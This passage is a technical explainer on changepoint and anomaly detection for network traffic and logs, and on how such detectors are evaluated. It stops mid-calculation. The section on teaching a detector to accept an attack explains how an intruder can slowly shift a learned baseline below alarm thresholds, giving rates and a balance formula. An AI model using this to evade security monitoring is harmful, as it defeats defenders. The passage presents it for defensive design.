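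Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average detection delay when the monitor restarts from zero after every false alarm and the real change happens in the distant future. Network monitoring is closer to this situation, since most traffic is legitimate and nobody switches a monitor off after one false alarm. Both proofs require independent readings and known distributions.

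In practice, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts usually detect a change about equally fast. Polunchenko and colleagues computed their delays for a rise of about a third of a standard deviation, which an operator might care about, with an average run length of 10,000. If the change came at the very start, CUSUM needed 105 readings and Shiryaev–Roberts 113. In long-term use with restarts, CUSUM needed 95.6 and Shiryaev–Roberts 94.0, a difference of less than 2%. For a nearly invisible rise, ten times smaller, with an average run length of 1,000, CUSUM needed 472 readings in long-term use and Shiryaev–Roberts 396, which is 16% fewer.

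### A test on a SYN flood

*Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods* (Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2012) tests both procedures on a recorded SYN flood against a chat server at the University of Michigan. In a SYN flood, attackers send so many connection requests that the server cannot answer legitimate ones. The attack began about 550 seconds into the recording and lasted ten minutes.

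The researchers counted connections in intervals of 20 milliseconds. Normal traffic averaged 1,669 connections per interval, with a standard deviation of 114. Attack traffic averaged 1,888, with a standard deviation of 218. The attack thus made traffic more variable as well as heavier, and the score that replaces L has a squared term to use this:

S = C₁Y + C₂Y² − C₃

Y is the reading's distance from the normal mean in standard deviations. The constants come from two design values, the ratio q of the normal standard deviation to the attack's, and the expected rise δ:

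C₁ = δq²,  C₂ = (1 − q²)/2,  C₃ = δ²q²/2 − log q

With these constants, S is exactly the log-likelihood ratio if normal and attack traffic both follow bell curves. The team took q = 0.52 from the data. The real rise was 1.9 standard deviations, but the team set δ to 1.5 to detect fainter attacks too. This makes the constants about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.96. A reading at the normal mean scores −0.96, and a reading two standard deviations above it scores +1.31. On average, a normal reading scores about −0.6 and an attack reading about +2.5.

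To choose the thresholds, the team drew readings at random from the normal traffic and adjusted h and A until each procedure had an average run length of about 500 samples, or ten seconds. This gave h = 6.68 and A = 1,900.

| | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | about 10 samples (0.2 seconds) | about 7 samples (0.14 seconds) |
| False alarms intended | 2 per 1,000 samples | 2 per 1,000 samples |
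| False alarms observed | about 7 per 1,000 samples | about 7 per 1,000 samples |

Both procedures were very fast, but they would raise more false alarms than a person could tolerate. At 50 samples a second, even the intended rate is 8,640 false alarms a day. The observed rate is about 30,000 a day, or one every three seconds.

The team accepted frequent false alarms for faster detection, but the time saved is hardly worth it in this case. A day contains 4.32 million samples, so for one false alarm a day the rule h = log γ gives a threshold of about 15.3 instead of 6.68. CUSUM's delay is roughly proportional to the threshold, so it would slightly more than double, to about 23 samples, which is still less than half a second in an attack that lasted ten minutes.

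This comparison is weak evidence because the procedures differed by only three samples in one attack. The design also used the attack's own standard deviation, which a defender would not know beforehand. Polunchenko and colleagues tested both procedures on a second recorded attack, a flood of ping requests, which they scaled down to a rise of about half a standard deviation to make it harder to detect. Shiryaev–Roberts needed 30 half-second samples to detect it, and CUSUM needed 36. Both results favour Shiryaev–Roberts, as the theory predicts, but two attacks are too few to show how large its advantage usually is.

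The second test also had too many false alarms. The design allowed one per 1,000 samples, but three occurred in the roughly 204 samples before the attack.

### Why there were too many false alarms

The rule for setting thresholds assumes that the operator knows the distribution of normal readings and that the readings are independent. The SYN-flood study shows what can go wrong when each assumption fails. If normal traffic had followed a bell curve, a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 1,900 would have guaranteed an average run length of at least 1,900 samples. In the simulation, the average was only 500. The simulated readings were independent, so the shortfall must come from the shape of the distribution, probably because extreme readings were slightly more common than under a bell curve. Tartakovsky and colleagues had found a good match between normal traffic and a bell curve, but a threshold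 like this depends on the tail, where the match is hard to judge by eye.

On the real recording, the average run length fell again, to about 143. The shape of the distribution cannot explain this second drop, because the simulation already used the real readings. The likely causes are dependence between neighbouring readings and changes in the normal level. The recording also contains a spike in traffic shortly before the attack.

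Because of these failures, a threshold of 15.3 would probably give more than one false alarm a day. An operator should start with it and raise it if the alarms come too often.

The distribution after the change matters less for false alarms. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the procedures still work with an imperfect score, though no longer optimally, as long as the score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it.

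Daily cycles can violate even this condition. With the constants from the SYN-flood study, the average score becomes positive once ordinary traffic rises by about 95 connections per interval, or 6%. The total then repeatedly climbs to the threshold without any attack. Traffic on most servers rises by far more than 6% between night and morning. When traffic falls below the expected level, attacks take longer to detect.

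To handle this, the team periodically re-estimates the normal mean and standard deviation. A seasonal baseline, such as Burgess's weekly one, can remove the regular part of the cycle first. Either way, the baseline has to adapt much more slowly than the detector accumulates evidence, or it will adjust to the change before the detector raises an alarm. Turcotte's *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Networks* instead builds the seasonal pattern into the changepoint model, so that an expected morning rise does not count as a change.

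Dependence between readings is harder to see on a graph but can do as much damage. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. High readings then tend to come in runs, and the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be with independent readings. The average run length grows roughly like e^(h/3) instead of e^h, so the threshold must be about three times as high to keep the same average run length, which roughly triples the delay.

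Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that many studies have found "seriously misleading conclusions" when people apply detectors for independent data to correlated data. For cases where only the mean changes, they describe a remedy in which the software predicts each reading from the previous one and scores the prediction error, or residual. In their example, the residual is the reading minus half the previous reading. The residuals are independent, so the usual thresholds apply.

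This restores the false alarm rate but not the speed of detection. A lasting rise of one standard deviation raises the residual by only 0.58 of its own standard deviation, so each reading gives a third as much evidence as an independent reading would. Correlated readings partly repeat one another, so no scoring method can make up the loss.

Another remedy is to estimate the variance of long sums from past data and scale the readings by it. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tests this in simulations with many sensors. In those simulations, the unadjusted method could lose its ability to detect changes because it "always alarms".

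For more complicated dependence between readings, the software can replace f and g with the probability of each reading given all earlier ones. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who proved that CUSUM remains close to optimal in this case when false alarms are rare. The simple recursion usually no longer works, so Lai proposed checking only for changes that started within a recent window. The operator also needs a model of how each reading depends on the past, which is much harder to obtain than a mean and a standard deviation.

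### Following the alarm with a slower check

Tartakovsky and colleagues suggest keeping the fast detector sensitive and having a slower one check its alarms. The second detector would use a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the traffic repeats at each frequency, then compare the result with the patterns of known attacks. This takes too much computation to run on all the traffic of a busy link, so it would run only when the first detector raised an alarm. People would see only the alarms that the second detector confirmed.

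The team proposed this combination without testing it. The second check would have to be extremely reliable, because if it wrongly confirmed 1% of the 30,000 daily false alarms, analysts would still receive 300 a day. It would also reject attacks with unfamiliar rhythms, and catching unfamiliar attacks is part of the reason for using anomaly detection. For the SYN flood, raising the first threshold seems better.

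A second check is more useful when the changes are real but harmless. Meta's FBDetect, for example, looks for software updates that waste computing power. It follows about 800,000 series of measurements and can find increases in processor use as small as 0.005 percentage points. But server failures, maintenance and bursts of demand also shift the measurements, for anything from seconds to hours. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *FBDetect* that typical changepoint detection would have a false positive rate of 99.7% in this environment. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms but also hide the small increases that Meta wants to find.

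FBDetect therefore uses CUSUM, together with another statistical method, only to find candidates in stored data. It then checks whether each change has gone away by itself and whether a seasonal pattern explains it. The first check took several attempts to develop. The original version ran CUSUM again on the data after the change and looked for an equal change in the opposite direction, but this wrongly dismissed real problems when the measurements dipped briefly afterwards. The current version also compares the pattern after the change with earlier patterns.

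Waiting to see whether a change lasts slows detection, so Meta runs two detection configurations on its largest platform for running code. One runs every 30 minutes and checks the latest three hours of data for increases of at least 3 percentage points. The other runs every two hours and looks for increases of 0.005 percentage points, using four hours of data plus another six to see whether the change persists.

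## Deciding whether an anomaly matters

FBDetect's extra checks dismiss changes that go away by themselves, but a lasting change may still be harmless. When a company hires an accountant, a new account starts opening payroll files every day. This change is improbable under the old baseline and it lasts, but nobody needs to respond to it. An intruder who creates an account to read the same files would cause the same change. To tell the two apart, the monitor or the analyst needs some idea of what intruders do.

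### Normal use and misuse

In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) treat every event as the output of one of two random processes, a normal process N (legitimate use) or a misuse process M. A normal event is of type x with probability n(x), and a misuse event is of type x with probability m(x). A baseline estimates only n(x), but finding the events most likely to have come from M requires both probabilities.

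Investigating events in descending order of the ratio m(x)/n(x) catches the most misuse possible at any given false alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This is the likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses, with misuse as the changed state.

In an invented example, a file server has four types of event. An intruder unfamiliar with the server spends much of the time listing folders and has little use for backups.

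| Event | Normal use, n(x) | Misuse, m(x) | m(x)/n(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a document | 90% | 49% | 0.54 |
| List the files in a folder | 6% | 48% | 8 |
| Log in from home | 3% | 2.99% | 1.0 |
| Restore a file from backup | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

Restoring a file is the rarest normal event, so an anomaly detector flags it first, even though it is strong evidence of a legitimate user. Listing a folder is six times as common in normal use, but it is the only event that is evidence of an intruder. If the staff can accept false alarms on 6% of normal events, the anomaly detector can flag restored files and home logins, which catches 3% of misuse events. A detector that ranks events by how much more common they are in misuse than in normal use flags folder listings instead and catches 48%.

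Javitz and Valdes described a similar case, an event that makes up 0.01% of one user's activity but only 0.0001% of everyone else's. Their detector, NIDES, would score the event as slightly suspicious because it is rare, but by the ratio it is evidence that the account's owner is at the keyboard. Javitz and Valdes considered such contradictions possible but not very likely.

Helman and Liepins also proved that the difference between n(x) and m(x) limits the accuracy of any detector. A simple version of the limit follows from adding up the event types that a detector flags:

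d − f = Σ (m(x) − n(x))

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The sum is largest when the detector flags every type that is more common in misuse than in normal use, and no others. On the file server, only folder listings qualify, so the largest possible difference is 48 − 6, or 42 percentage points. No amount of data or computing power can improve on this if the detector judges these events one at a time. If an intruder copies the owner's habits exactly, the difference is zero and the detector can do no better than guess.

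In practice, detectors can fall far short of the limit. According to Helman and Liepins, more historical data generally helps, as does choosing better attributes to record. For example, if the server's log included each folder's name, listings of the payroll folder might have a much higher ratio than other listings.

### The attacker model inside a plain anomaly detector

Ranking events by rarity also relies on an assumption about attackers. If m(x) is the same for every type of event, then m(x)/n(x) is highest where n(x) is lowest, so this ranking is the best possible. On the file server, this would mean that an intruder restores backups as often as they open documents.

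Helman and colleagues had suggested this even spread as a convenient simplification, but Javitz and Valdes thought it unjustified. They also pointed out that most reasonable tests are close to optimal against some imagined intruder, so a proof of optimality is worth little unless someone checks that real intruders behave like the imagined one.

Javitz and Valdes decided not to model intruders in NIDES, and called this probably the most influential decision in its design. They made it because they had too few examples of intrusions, and future intruders might behave differently from past ones. A separate set of rules could also detect known intrusion methods more accurately. SRI's first prototype had used the ordinary behaviour of other users as a stand-in for intruders. It could easily distinguish one user from another, but Javitz and Valdes doubted that an intruder would behave like another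 ordinary user.

### Why learning works better elsewhere

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but few network operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better at recognising what resembles its training examples than at finding what is new. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, and only has to decide which of the two a message resembles more. An anomaly detector trains on normal traffic alone and treats everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2010, but a better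 network trained on normal traffic only improves the estimate of n(x) and provides no information about m(x).

Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A missed attack can do serious damage, while an online shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book. Because attacks are rare compared with normal activity, analysts also spend much of their time on false alarms.

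Sommer and Paxson called their third problem the semantic gap, the difference between knowing that traffic is unusual and knowing what it means for the organisation. The meaning often depends on local policy. A university may allow file-sharing traffic that a bank forbids, and the data for a model trained only on traffic doesn't include those policies.

Finally, normal traffic varies a great deal, so new but harmless patterns appear all the time. Even within one network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change unpredictably over seconds or hours. Sommer and Paxson also criticised the data that researchers use to test detectors.

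"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) treats anomaly detection as still worth pursuing, but advises designers to start from a particular threat and ask how much harm a missed attack would do and how hard an attacker would try to avoid detection. The detector should have a narrow scope, and its designers should be able to explain why the chosen measurements would differ during an attack. They should also study individual alarms, including the correct ones, because a detector can be right for an irrelevant reason. Machine learning may sometimes be most useful for discovering which measurements matter, so that a programmer can write a simple rule.

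### Narrower detectors and more evidence

When a detector has a narrow scope, its alarms are less likely to have harmless explanations. Suppose a web form's five-digit postcode field receives 3,000 characters. Hardly any customer would type that, but an attacker trying to overload the program behind the form might. The analyst also knows from the alarm where to look. But an organisation needs many such detectors, and each one covers only the threat its designers had in mind.

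Combining several events can also help. If one event in 1,000 on the file server is misuse, a single folder listing raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Three listings by the same account multiply the original odds by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, which raises the probability to about 34%. This assumes that successive events are independent and that either the owner or an intruder produced all three. Someone looking for a lost file might also list several folders in a row, so the true figure would be lower. Sommer and Paxson also recommended combining data over time, because traffic varies less over days than over minutes.

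Designers can also give the detector a rough model of an attacker. Researchers have tried this in simulations where an intruder starts on one machine and spreads by sending a few extra messages to others. Their detector calculates the probability of the traffic if there is an intruder, averaged over the routes the intruder could take, and compares it to the probability if there is none. A plain anomaly detector uses only the second probability.

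Some of the simulated networks used connections and traffic rates taken from login records at Los Alamos. On these networks, the detector with an attacker model did better than the plain detector, though sometimes only slightly better than guessing. The plain detector was sometimes no better than guessing. One reason is that an unusually quiet hour is also improbable, so the plain detector could flag it. With an attacker model, a quiet hour is improbable whether or not there is an attack, so it has little effect on the ratio of the two probabilities.

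In one test, the detector did better than a plain anomaly detector even though its attacker model was partly wrong. The model assumed the intruder would go straight to the target, but the simulated intruder also tried machines along the way. The mismatch was mild, however, and the detector had been given the intruder's starting machine. The detector also ignored all activity off the expected path, however strange, so operators should probably keep a plain anomaly detector running as well.

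### How widely security teams use anomaly detection

It is hard to find out how far practice has changed since 2010. The best-known surveys of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, come from the SANS Institute, a training company. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. This category is much broader than anomaly detection and presumably includes general-purpose chatbots, so the figures do not show how many teams rely on a learned baseline.

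In the previous year's survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), AI and machine-learning tools came last in satisfaction, and 42% of centres used them without any customisation. That is a poor way to run an anomaly detector, because normal behaviour differs between networks. The survey also found that 85% of respondents' main trigger for a response was alerts from endpoint security software, which runs on individual computers. Such products often combine signatures with models of behaviour, so some of these alerts may come from anomaly detection without the respondents knowing.

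More detailed studies are small. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 practitioners about language models, lists four earlier studies of machine-learning tools in security centres. Those studies had 6 to 21 participants each.

Individual companies provide good evidence about faults. Meta runs changepoint detection on hundreds of thousands of series, but other large companies still depend on hand-written rules. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an internet company with more than 200 systems and over 200,000 alert rules. Many rules use fixed thresholds, such as an alert whenever processor use exceeds 40%. More than 70% of the systems average at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produce tens of thousands a day without any failure.

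### From alarms to incidents

Whatever method produces the alarms, someone has to reduce them to a list people can work through. Suppose a database fails and 40 services that depend on it each raise an alarm every minute. After half an hour there are 1,200 alarms, all with the same cause.

Removing duplicates leaves one alarm per service. NIDES did an early version of this by notifying the security officer only when the alert level changed, because a user's score could stay high for a long time. Grouping then combines the 40 remaining alarms into one incident, since all the services use the same database. Software can group alarms using a map of the dependencies or by learning which alarms tend to occur together. Both steps can hide problems. For example, a second fault that starts during the same half hour may be grouped with the first.

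Adding context narrows the semantic gap. An analyst who sees that an administrator updated the database five minutes before the failure has a likely explanation. For an unusual login, useful context might include the employee's job, travel plans and recent password changes. Javitz and Valdes wanted the security officer to see which commands a user had started or stopped using, so that the officer could dismiss false alarms faster. In the 2026 SANS survey, Crowley reports that practitioners still complain of too many unrelated alerts and too little context.

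The last step is to rank anomalies by expected cost, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the likely damage, because the anomaly score alone is a poor guide to priority. A 2% chance that someone is copying a customer database, at a cost of $1 million, has an expected cost of $20,000. A 60% chance of a fault on a test server, at a cost of $500, has an expected cost of only $300, even though the test server may well have the higher anomaly score.

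### What AlertGuardian removes

AlertGuardian automates most of this work. To find noise, Yu and colleagues created an artificial alert that goes off every minute, then trained a small neural network on records of which alerts occur in the same minute. AlertGuardian hides real alerts that the network associates closely with the artificial one, treating them as noise. Many of these come from overly sensitive thresholds. Before training, the team replaced details such as machine identifiers with general labels so that the network could learn about types of alert instead of individual machines.

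The team trained the filter on six days of alerts from each of four cloud systems and tested it on the next three days. The table shows the share of alerts each method removed.

| Method | Games | Office | Media | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only high-severity alerts | 85.0% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Suppress similar alerts within a minute | 88.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Keep one alert per cluster | 91.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
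| AlertGuardian | 95.1% | 93.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

AlertGuardian leaves only about half as many alerts as clustering, the next best method. But a filter could remove 100% of alerts by hiding everything, so it is more important to know how many critical alerts survive. Yu and colleagues identified the critical alerts from engineers' incident reports. For the gaming system, they give an F1 score of 0.92. This score combines precision P, the share of surviving alerts that are critical, with recall R, the share of critical alerts that survive:

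F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.92 requires a recall of at least 85%, even with perfect precision, so the filter hid at most about 15% of the critical alerts. The clustering and suppression methods lost more of them.

Losing 15% of the critical alerts would matter less than it seems to. The filter cut the gaming system's alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000, and by the same formula, at least 85% of those 15,000 were critical. The system's test data contain 138 incidents in nine days, or about 15 a day, so a typical incident may produce more than 800 critical alerts. Engineers can lose some of these as long as a few remain for each incident. The F1 score counts alerts, but the share of incidents that lost all their alerts would be a better measure of the filter's safety.

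A language model then reads the surviving alerts together with internal documents and past incident tickets. It decides whether an engineer needs to act and, if so, writes a summary with a probable cause and a remedy. On the gaming data, it was right about whether action was needed 98.5% of the time and about the cause 90.5% of the time. Without the documents, these figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%, which is good evidence that context helps. After the company introduced AlertGuardian on this system, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. Other changes may have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison on one system.

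AlertGuardian also proposes changes to the rules that cause the noise, and engineers accepted 375 of its 1,174 proposals. They accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules but only about 11% of proposals to add time-based conditions, such as silencing an alert during nightly maintenance. Duplicate rules are much easier to identify than times when an alert is safe to ignore.

These results may not apply to intrusions. An outage eventually affects users, so engineers learn which alerts were critical. If nobody discovers an intrusion, engineers never label its alerts as critical, and a filter that hides them can still get an excellent score.

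### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

AlertGuardian's filter learns to treat constant alerts as noise. If an intrusion had set off the same alert throughout the six days of training, the filter would probably have learned to hide that alert. A detector that keeps learning gives an attacker more opportunities, because the attacker can also change the baseline after the initial training.

NIDES, for example, updated its profile of each user every night, and Javitz and Valdes recommended a setting that halves the weight of old records every 30 days. Suppose an intruder runs a new command often enough to make up 5% of a user's records each day, and the daily number of records stays the same. The command's share in the profile is 2.5% after 30 days and 3.75% after 60. If the command's sudden appearance would raise an alarm, the intruder can start with a much smaller share and increase it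 slowly.

A detector's learning rate limits how fast an attacker can shift its baseline. Suppose the baseline is 100 connections, the detector raises an alarm at 30 above the baseline, and each new weekly reading has a weight of 0.3. An attacker who keeps every reading just below the alarm can raise the baseline by about 9 connections a week, doubling it in 12 weeks. With a weight of 0.1, doubling takes 34 weeks, but the detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes.

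It also matters how much of the data the attacker controls. Suppose an attacker supplies a share v of the readings, always just below an alarm at a distance R above the current baseline, while the other readings stay at their original average. The attacker's readings pull the baseline up and the others pull it back. The two forces balance when the baseline has moved by

D = R × v / (1 − v)

With R at 30, an attacker who supplies 10% of the readings can move the baseline by about 3 connections on average. An attacker who supplies half can move it by 30, and one who supplies all can move it without limit. A baseline that pools many users is therefore harder to shift than one for a single account, whose readings an intruder may control completely.

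Some detectors leave readings that raise an alarm out of their baseline, but they can still be taught gradually to accept abnormal behaviour, because each step stays below the threshold. A better defence is to keep an old copy of the baseline, perhaps from six months ago, and compare it with the current one, so that many small steps appear as one large change. Ordinary growth also appears in this comparison, so someone who knows the business has to review the differences. Reviewing a few large changes twice a year still takes much less time than approving every nightly update.

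## Testing a detector before relying on it

An operator can test a detector on old records by fitting the baseline to the earlier ones and running the detector on the later ones, with harmful events left as rare as they are in practice. The operator should also run a much simpler detector on the same records for comparison. The most useful results are the number of alarms per day and the share of deliberately added faults that the detector finds. Published tests often leave out one or more of these steps, and some of their scores are very misleading.

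### Training on the past and testing on the future

Researchers often shuffle their records before splitting them into training and test data. The detector then trains on some records that were created after the ones it is tested on, which could never happen in real use. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the detector during training.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured the effect on two widely used public data sets. HDFS contains the file-system logs on which Du and colleagues tested DeepLog, and BGL comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. The team trained its detectors on labelled examples and scored them by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each real anomaly when observations are ranked from the highest anomaly score to the lowest. A random ranking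 scores about the base rate, which is 0.10 for BGL.

| Detector | BGL, shuffled | BGL, in time order |
|---|---|---|
| Template counts, boosted decision trees | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Words in the templates, boosted decision trees | 0.992 | 0.676 |
| Template counts, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Order of templates, neural network | 0.946 | 0.236 |

New log messages are probably one reason for the fall. Of the 2,746 templates in BGL, 1,222 first appeared in the last 30% of the record, which was the test period. More than half of the anomalous test windows (groups of 100 consecutive lines) contained at least one of these new templates. A detector that counts templates treats all the new ones as unknown, but one that processes their text may recognise some of the words.

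Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the test period could also have been unusually hard. Xiao and colleagues moved the cutoff to four dates and tested on the next tenth of the record each time, and the first detector in the table scored 0.902, 0.376, 0.588 and 0.332. An operator should therefore try several cutoffs.

The 575,061 sessions in HDFS, each following one block of data, have only 589 different sets of template counts. After shuffling, 99.95% of the test sessions had exactly the same counts as some training session, so a detector could do well by memorising the training counts. The sessions have no reliable time order, so the team could not split them by time and instead put all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. One detector's average precision then fell from 1.000 to 0.624. This test is harsher than real use, where most new sessions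 would repeat familiar patterns.

Shuffling seems to matter much less for detectors that train without labels. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, tested four such detectors and found almost no average difference between shuffled and time-ordered data. But a decision tree that trained on labels improved from an F1 score of 0.789 to 0.963 when they shuffled the data. Keeping the records in time order still takes no extra effort, and it is the only way to test how a detector performs after a software update.

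A cruder kind of leakage is testing a detector on records it trained on. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) describe making this mistake in *TriCalRAG* with their own version of DeepLog. They first tested it on normal sequences from its training data and got an F1 score of 0.913. When they used normal sequences it had not seen, the score was 0.698, with a precision of 58% and a detection rate of 87%.

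### One detector at four base rates

Even the corrected score overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because half of the sequences in that test were anomalies. The effect of the base rate is easiest to see with a detector that has published counts.

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) tests simple detection methods on six public data sets. Its code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, gives the results of an example run on HDFS. One detector compares each session's template counts with those of normal training sessions. It found 16,674 of the 16,838 anomalous sessions (99.0%) and raised false alarms on 1,373 of the 552,640 normal ones (0.25%).

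Many studies would summarise this detector by the area under its ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal observation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The curve never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so the area for this detector is at least 0.990 × (1 − 0.0025), or about 0.988.

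The table shows what the same detector would do with a million sessions at different base rates.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,130 | 1,242 | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| 3.0% (as in the test) | 29,279 | 2,411 | 92% | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 2,482 | 29% | 0.44 |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's site) | 20 | 2,484 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

The area under the ROC curve is the same in every row, because the detection rate depends only on the anomalies and the false alarm rate only on the normal sessions. In the last row, an analyst would have to dismiss about 125 false alarms for each true alarm. The first row shows why good results on data that are half anomalies are a poor guide to precision in real use.

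On such balanced data, a detector that flags every sequence has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, so its F1 score is 0.67. DeepLog's corrected score of 0.698 is only slightly higher. The published figures imply that DeepLog flagged 37 of the 60 normal sequences in the test, a false alarm rate of 62%. If only 1% of sequences were anomalies, its precision would be about 1.4%. This result is weak evidence against DeepLog, because Patel and colleagues trained it on only 240 sequences per data set.

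The study mainly examined language models, some of which flagged nearly everything as anomalous. Without examples in its prompt, Mistral-Small flagged 99% of the BGL incidents and all of those from OpenStack, a cloud platform. It was right about half the time, no better than random guessing, yet its F1 scores were still at least 0.67. Reporting the share of observations that a detector flags makes this failure obvious.

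### Scores that match the analyst's work

Average precision is more informative than the ROC area when harmful events are rare, provided the test data have a realistic base rate. But it covers the whole ranking, and analysts only look at the top. Xiao and colleagues also measured what an analyst would find by reviewing a fixed share of the observations, starting from the top. In one experiment, they trained a detector on HDFS and applied it to BGL, whose message templates it had already seen without labels. On average, 45% of the top 1% of windows were real anomalies, but these were only 4.4% of all the anomalies. Even a perfect ranking would have put only about 10% of the anomalies in the top 1%, because about a tenth of the windows were anomalous. The results varied widely between runs.

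An operator can use the review budget to work out how many alarms the team can investigate each day. If the HDFS detector watched a million sessions a day at Axelsson's base rate, it would raise about 2,500 alarms, more than any team could handle. Counting alarms doesn't require labels, so the operator can start by running the detector on a few weeks of ordinary records. If the count is far too high, there is no reason to spend money on labelling until someone has raised the threshold or improved the baseline.

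The base rate of anomalies can also differ between the training and test data. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) split logs from the Spirit supercomputer by time. Anomalies made up 48.5% of the training sequences but only 3.5% of the test sequences. The test data from another supercomputer, Thunderbird, had only 27 anomalous sequences, so missing one more would lower the detection rate by almost four percentage points. Reports should give the number of anomalies as well as the rates.

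The number of harmless observations limits what a test can show about false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless observations, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 normal sequences, that upper limit is 5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson's site would need, an operator would need to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless observations without a false alarm.

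### Comparison with a trivial detector

A high score may only mean that the test was easy. Running a very simple detector on the same data takes little effort and can show whether it was. The simple rules in the repository used about 1% of the normal HDFS sessions for training.

| What the rule flags | Anomalous sessions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A template that never appeared in training | 36% | 95 |
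| An unusual session length | 37% | 56 |
| Unfamiliar pairs of consecutive templates | 80% | 1,311 |
| Unfamiliar runs of three templates | 93% | 3,273 |
| Unfamiliar template counts | 99% | 1,373 |

The most successful rule ignores the order of events. Landauer and colleagues concluded that most anomalies in the common data sets are not directly related to order, and that high detection rates do not require advanced methods. These data sets are therefore a poor test of a neural network that learns sequences. Such a network may be much more useful on other logs.

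On BGL, flagging every line whose template was absent from training found 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.993. But the script chose its training lines at random from the whole record. If it had trained on earlier lines and tested on later ones, many harmless templates would also have been new, so the rule might have raised more false alarms.

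A simple detector that works on one data set can fail on another. Nyyssölä and colleagues tested 672 setups, combining seven data sets, four detectors, three ways of representing a log line and eight ways of preparing the data. No method was best on every data set. A detector that counts words it has never seen was nearly perfect on one supercomputer's logs when the training data contained no anomalies. It did badly on logs from microservices, where the lines typical of a failure also appeared in normal runs, only less often.

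The choice of data set affected the results more than any other choice. The average ROC area ranged from 0.47 on Spirit to 0.85 on HDFS, while the averages for the four detectors were all between 0.57 and 0.66. Two-thirds of the lines in Spirit are labelled anomalous, so a detector that treats rare lines as suspicious will often rank normal lines above anomalous ones. It is questionable whether events that common should count as anomalies.

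Removing anomalies from the training data raised the average ROC area from 0.538 to 0.702, though not every data set benefited. Part of the gain came from the unseen-word detector, which cannot work if the anomalies' words are already in its vocabulary. Operators rarely have the labels they would need to remove individual anomalies, but Nyyssölä and colleagues suggest training on days when engineers have confirmed that the system was stable. This is safer for detecting faults than for detecting intrusions, because an intrusion may not disturb the system at all.

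The same problem exists outside logs. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector that only counts how many of an observation's features fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On ADBench, a collection of 57 data sets, it ranked second of five, ahead of three established or recent methods, although the differences were not statistically significant. Yet it cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's features has an ordinary value on its own.

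### Point adjustment in time series

Tests on metrics have had similar problems. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that popular time-series benchmarks were creating an "illusion of progress". Many of the anomalies were so obvious that one line of code could find them. Some data sets had unrealistically many anomalies, and others had wrong labels. Anomalies also tended to come near the end of a series, perhaps because the recording stopped when the machine failed. A detector could therefore do well by flagging the last few readings.

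A common scoring rule, called point adjustment, made the results even harder to interpret. An anomaly in a metric often lasts for many readings, and an operator needs only one alarm to notice it. So if a detector flags any reading within a labelled anomaly, the scorer counts every reading in that anomaly as detected, but it still counts false alarms one reading at a time.

This rule can give random guesses an excellent score. Suppose a test has 30,000 readings, including ten anomalies of 300 readings each, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one reading in a given anomaly is

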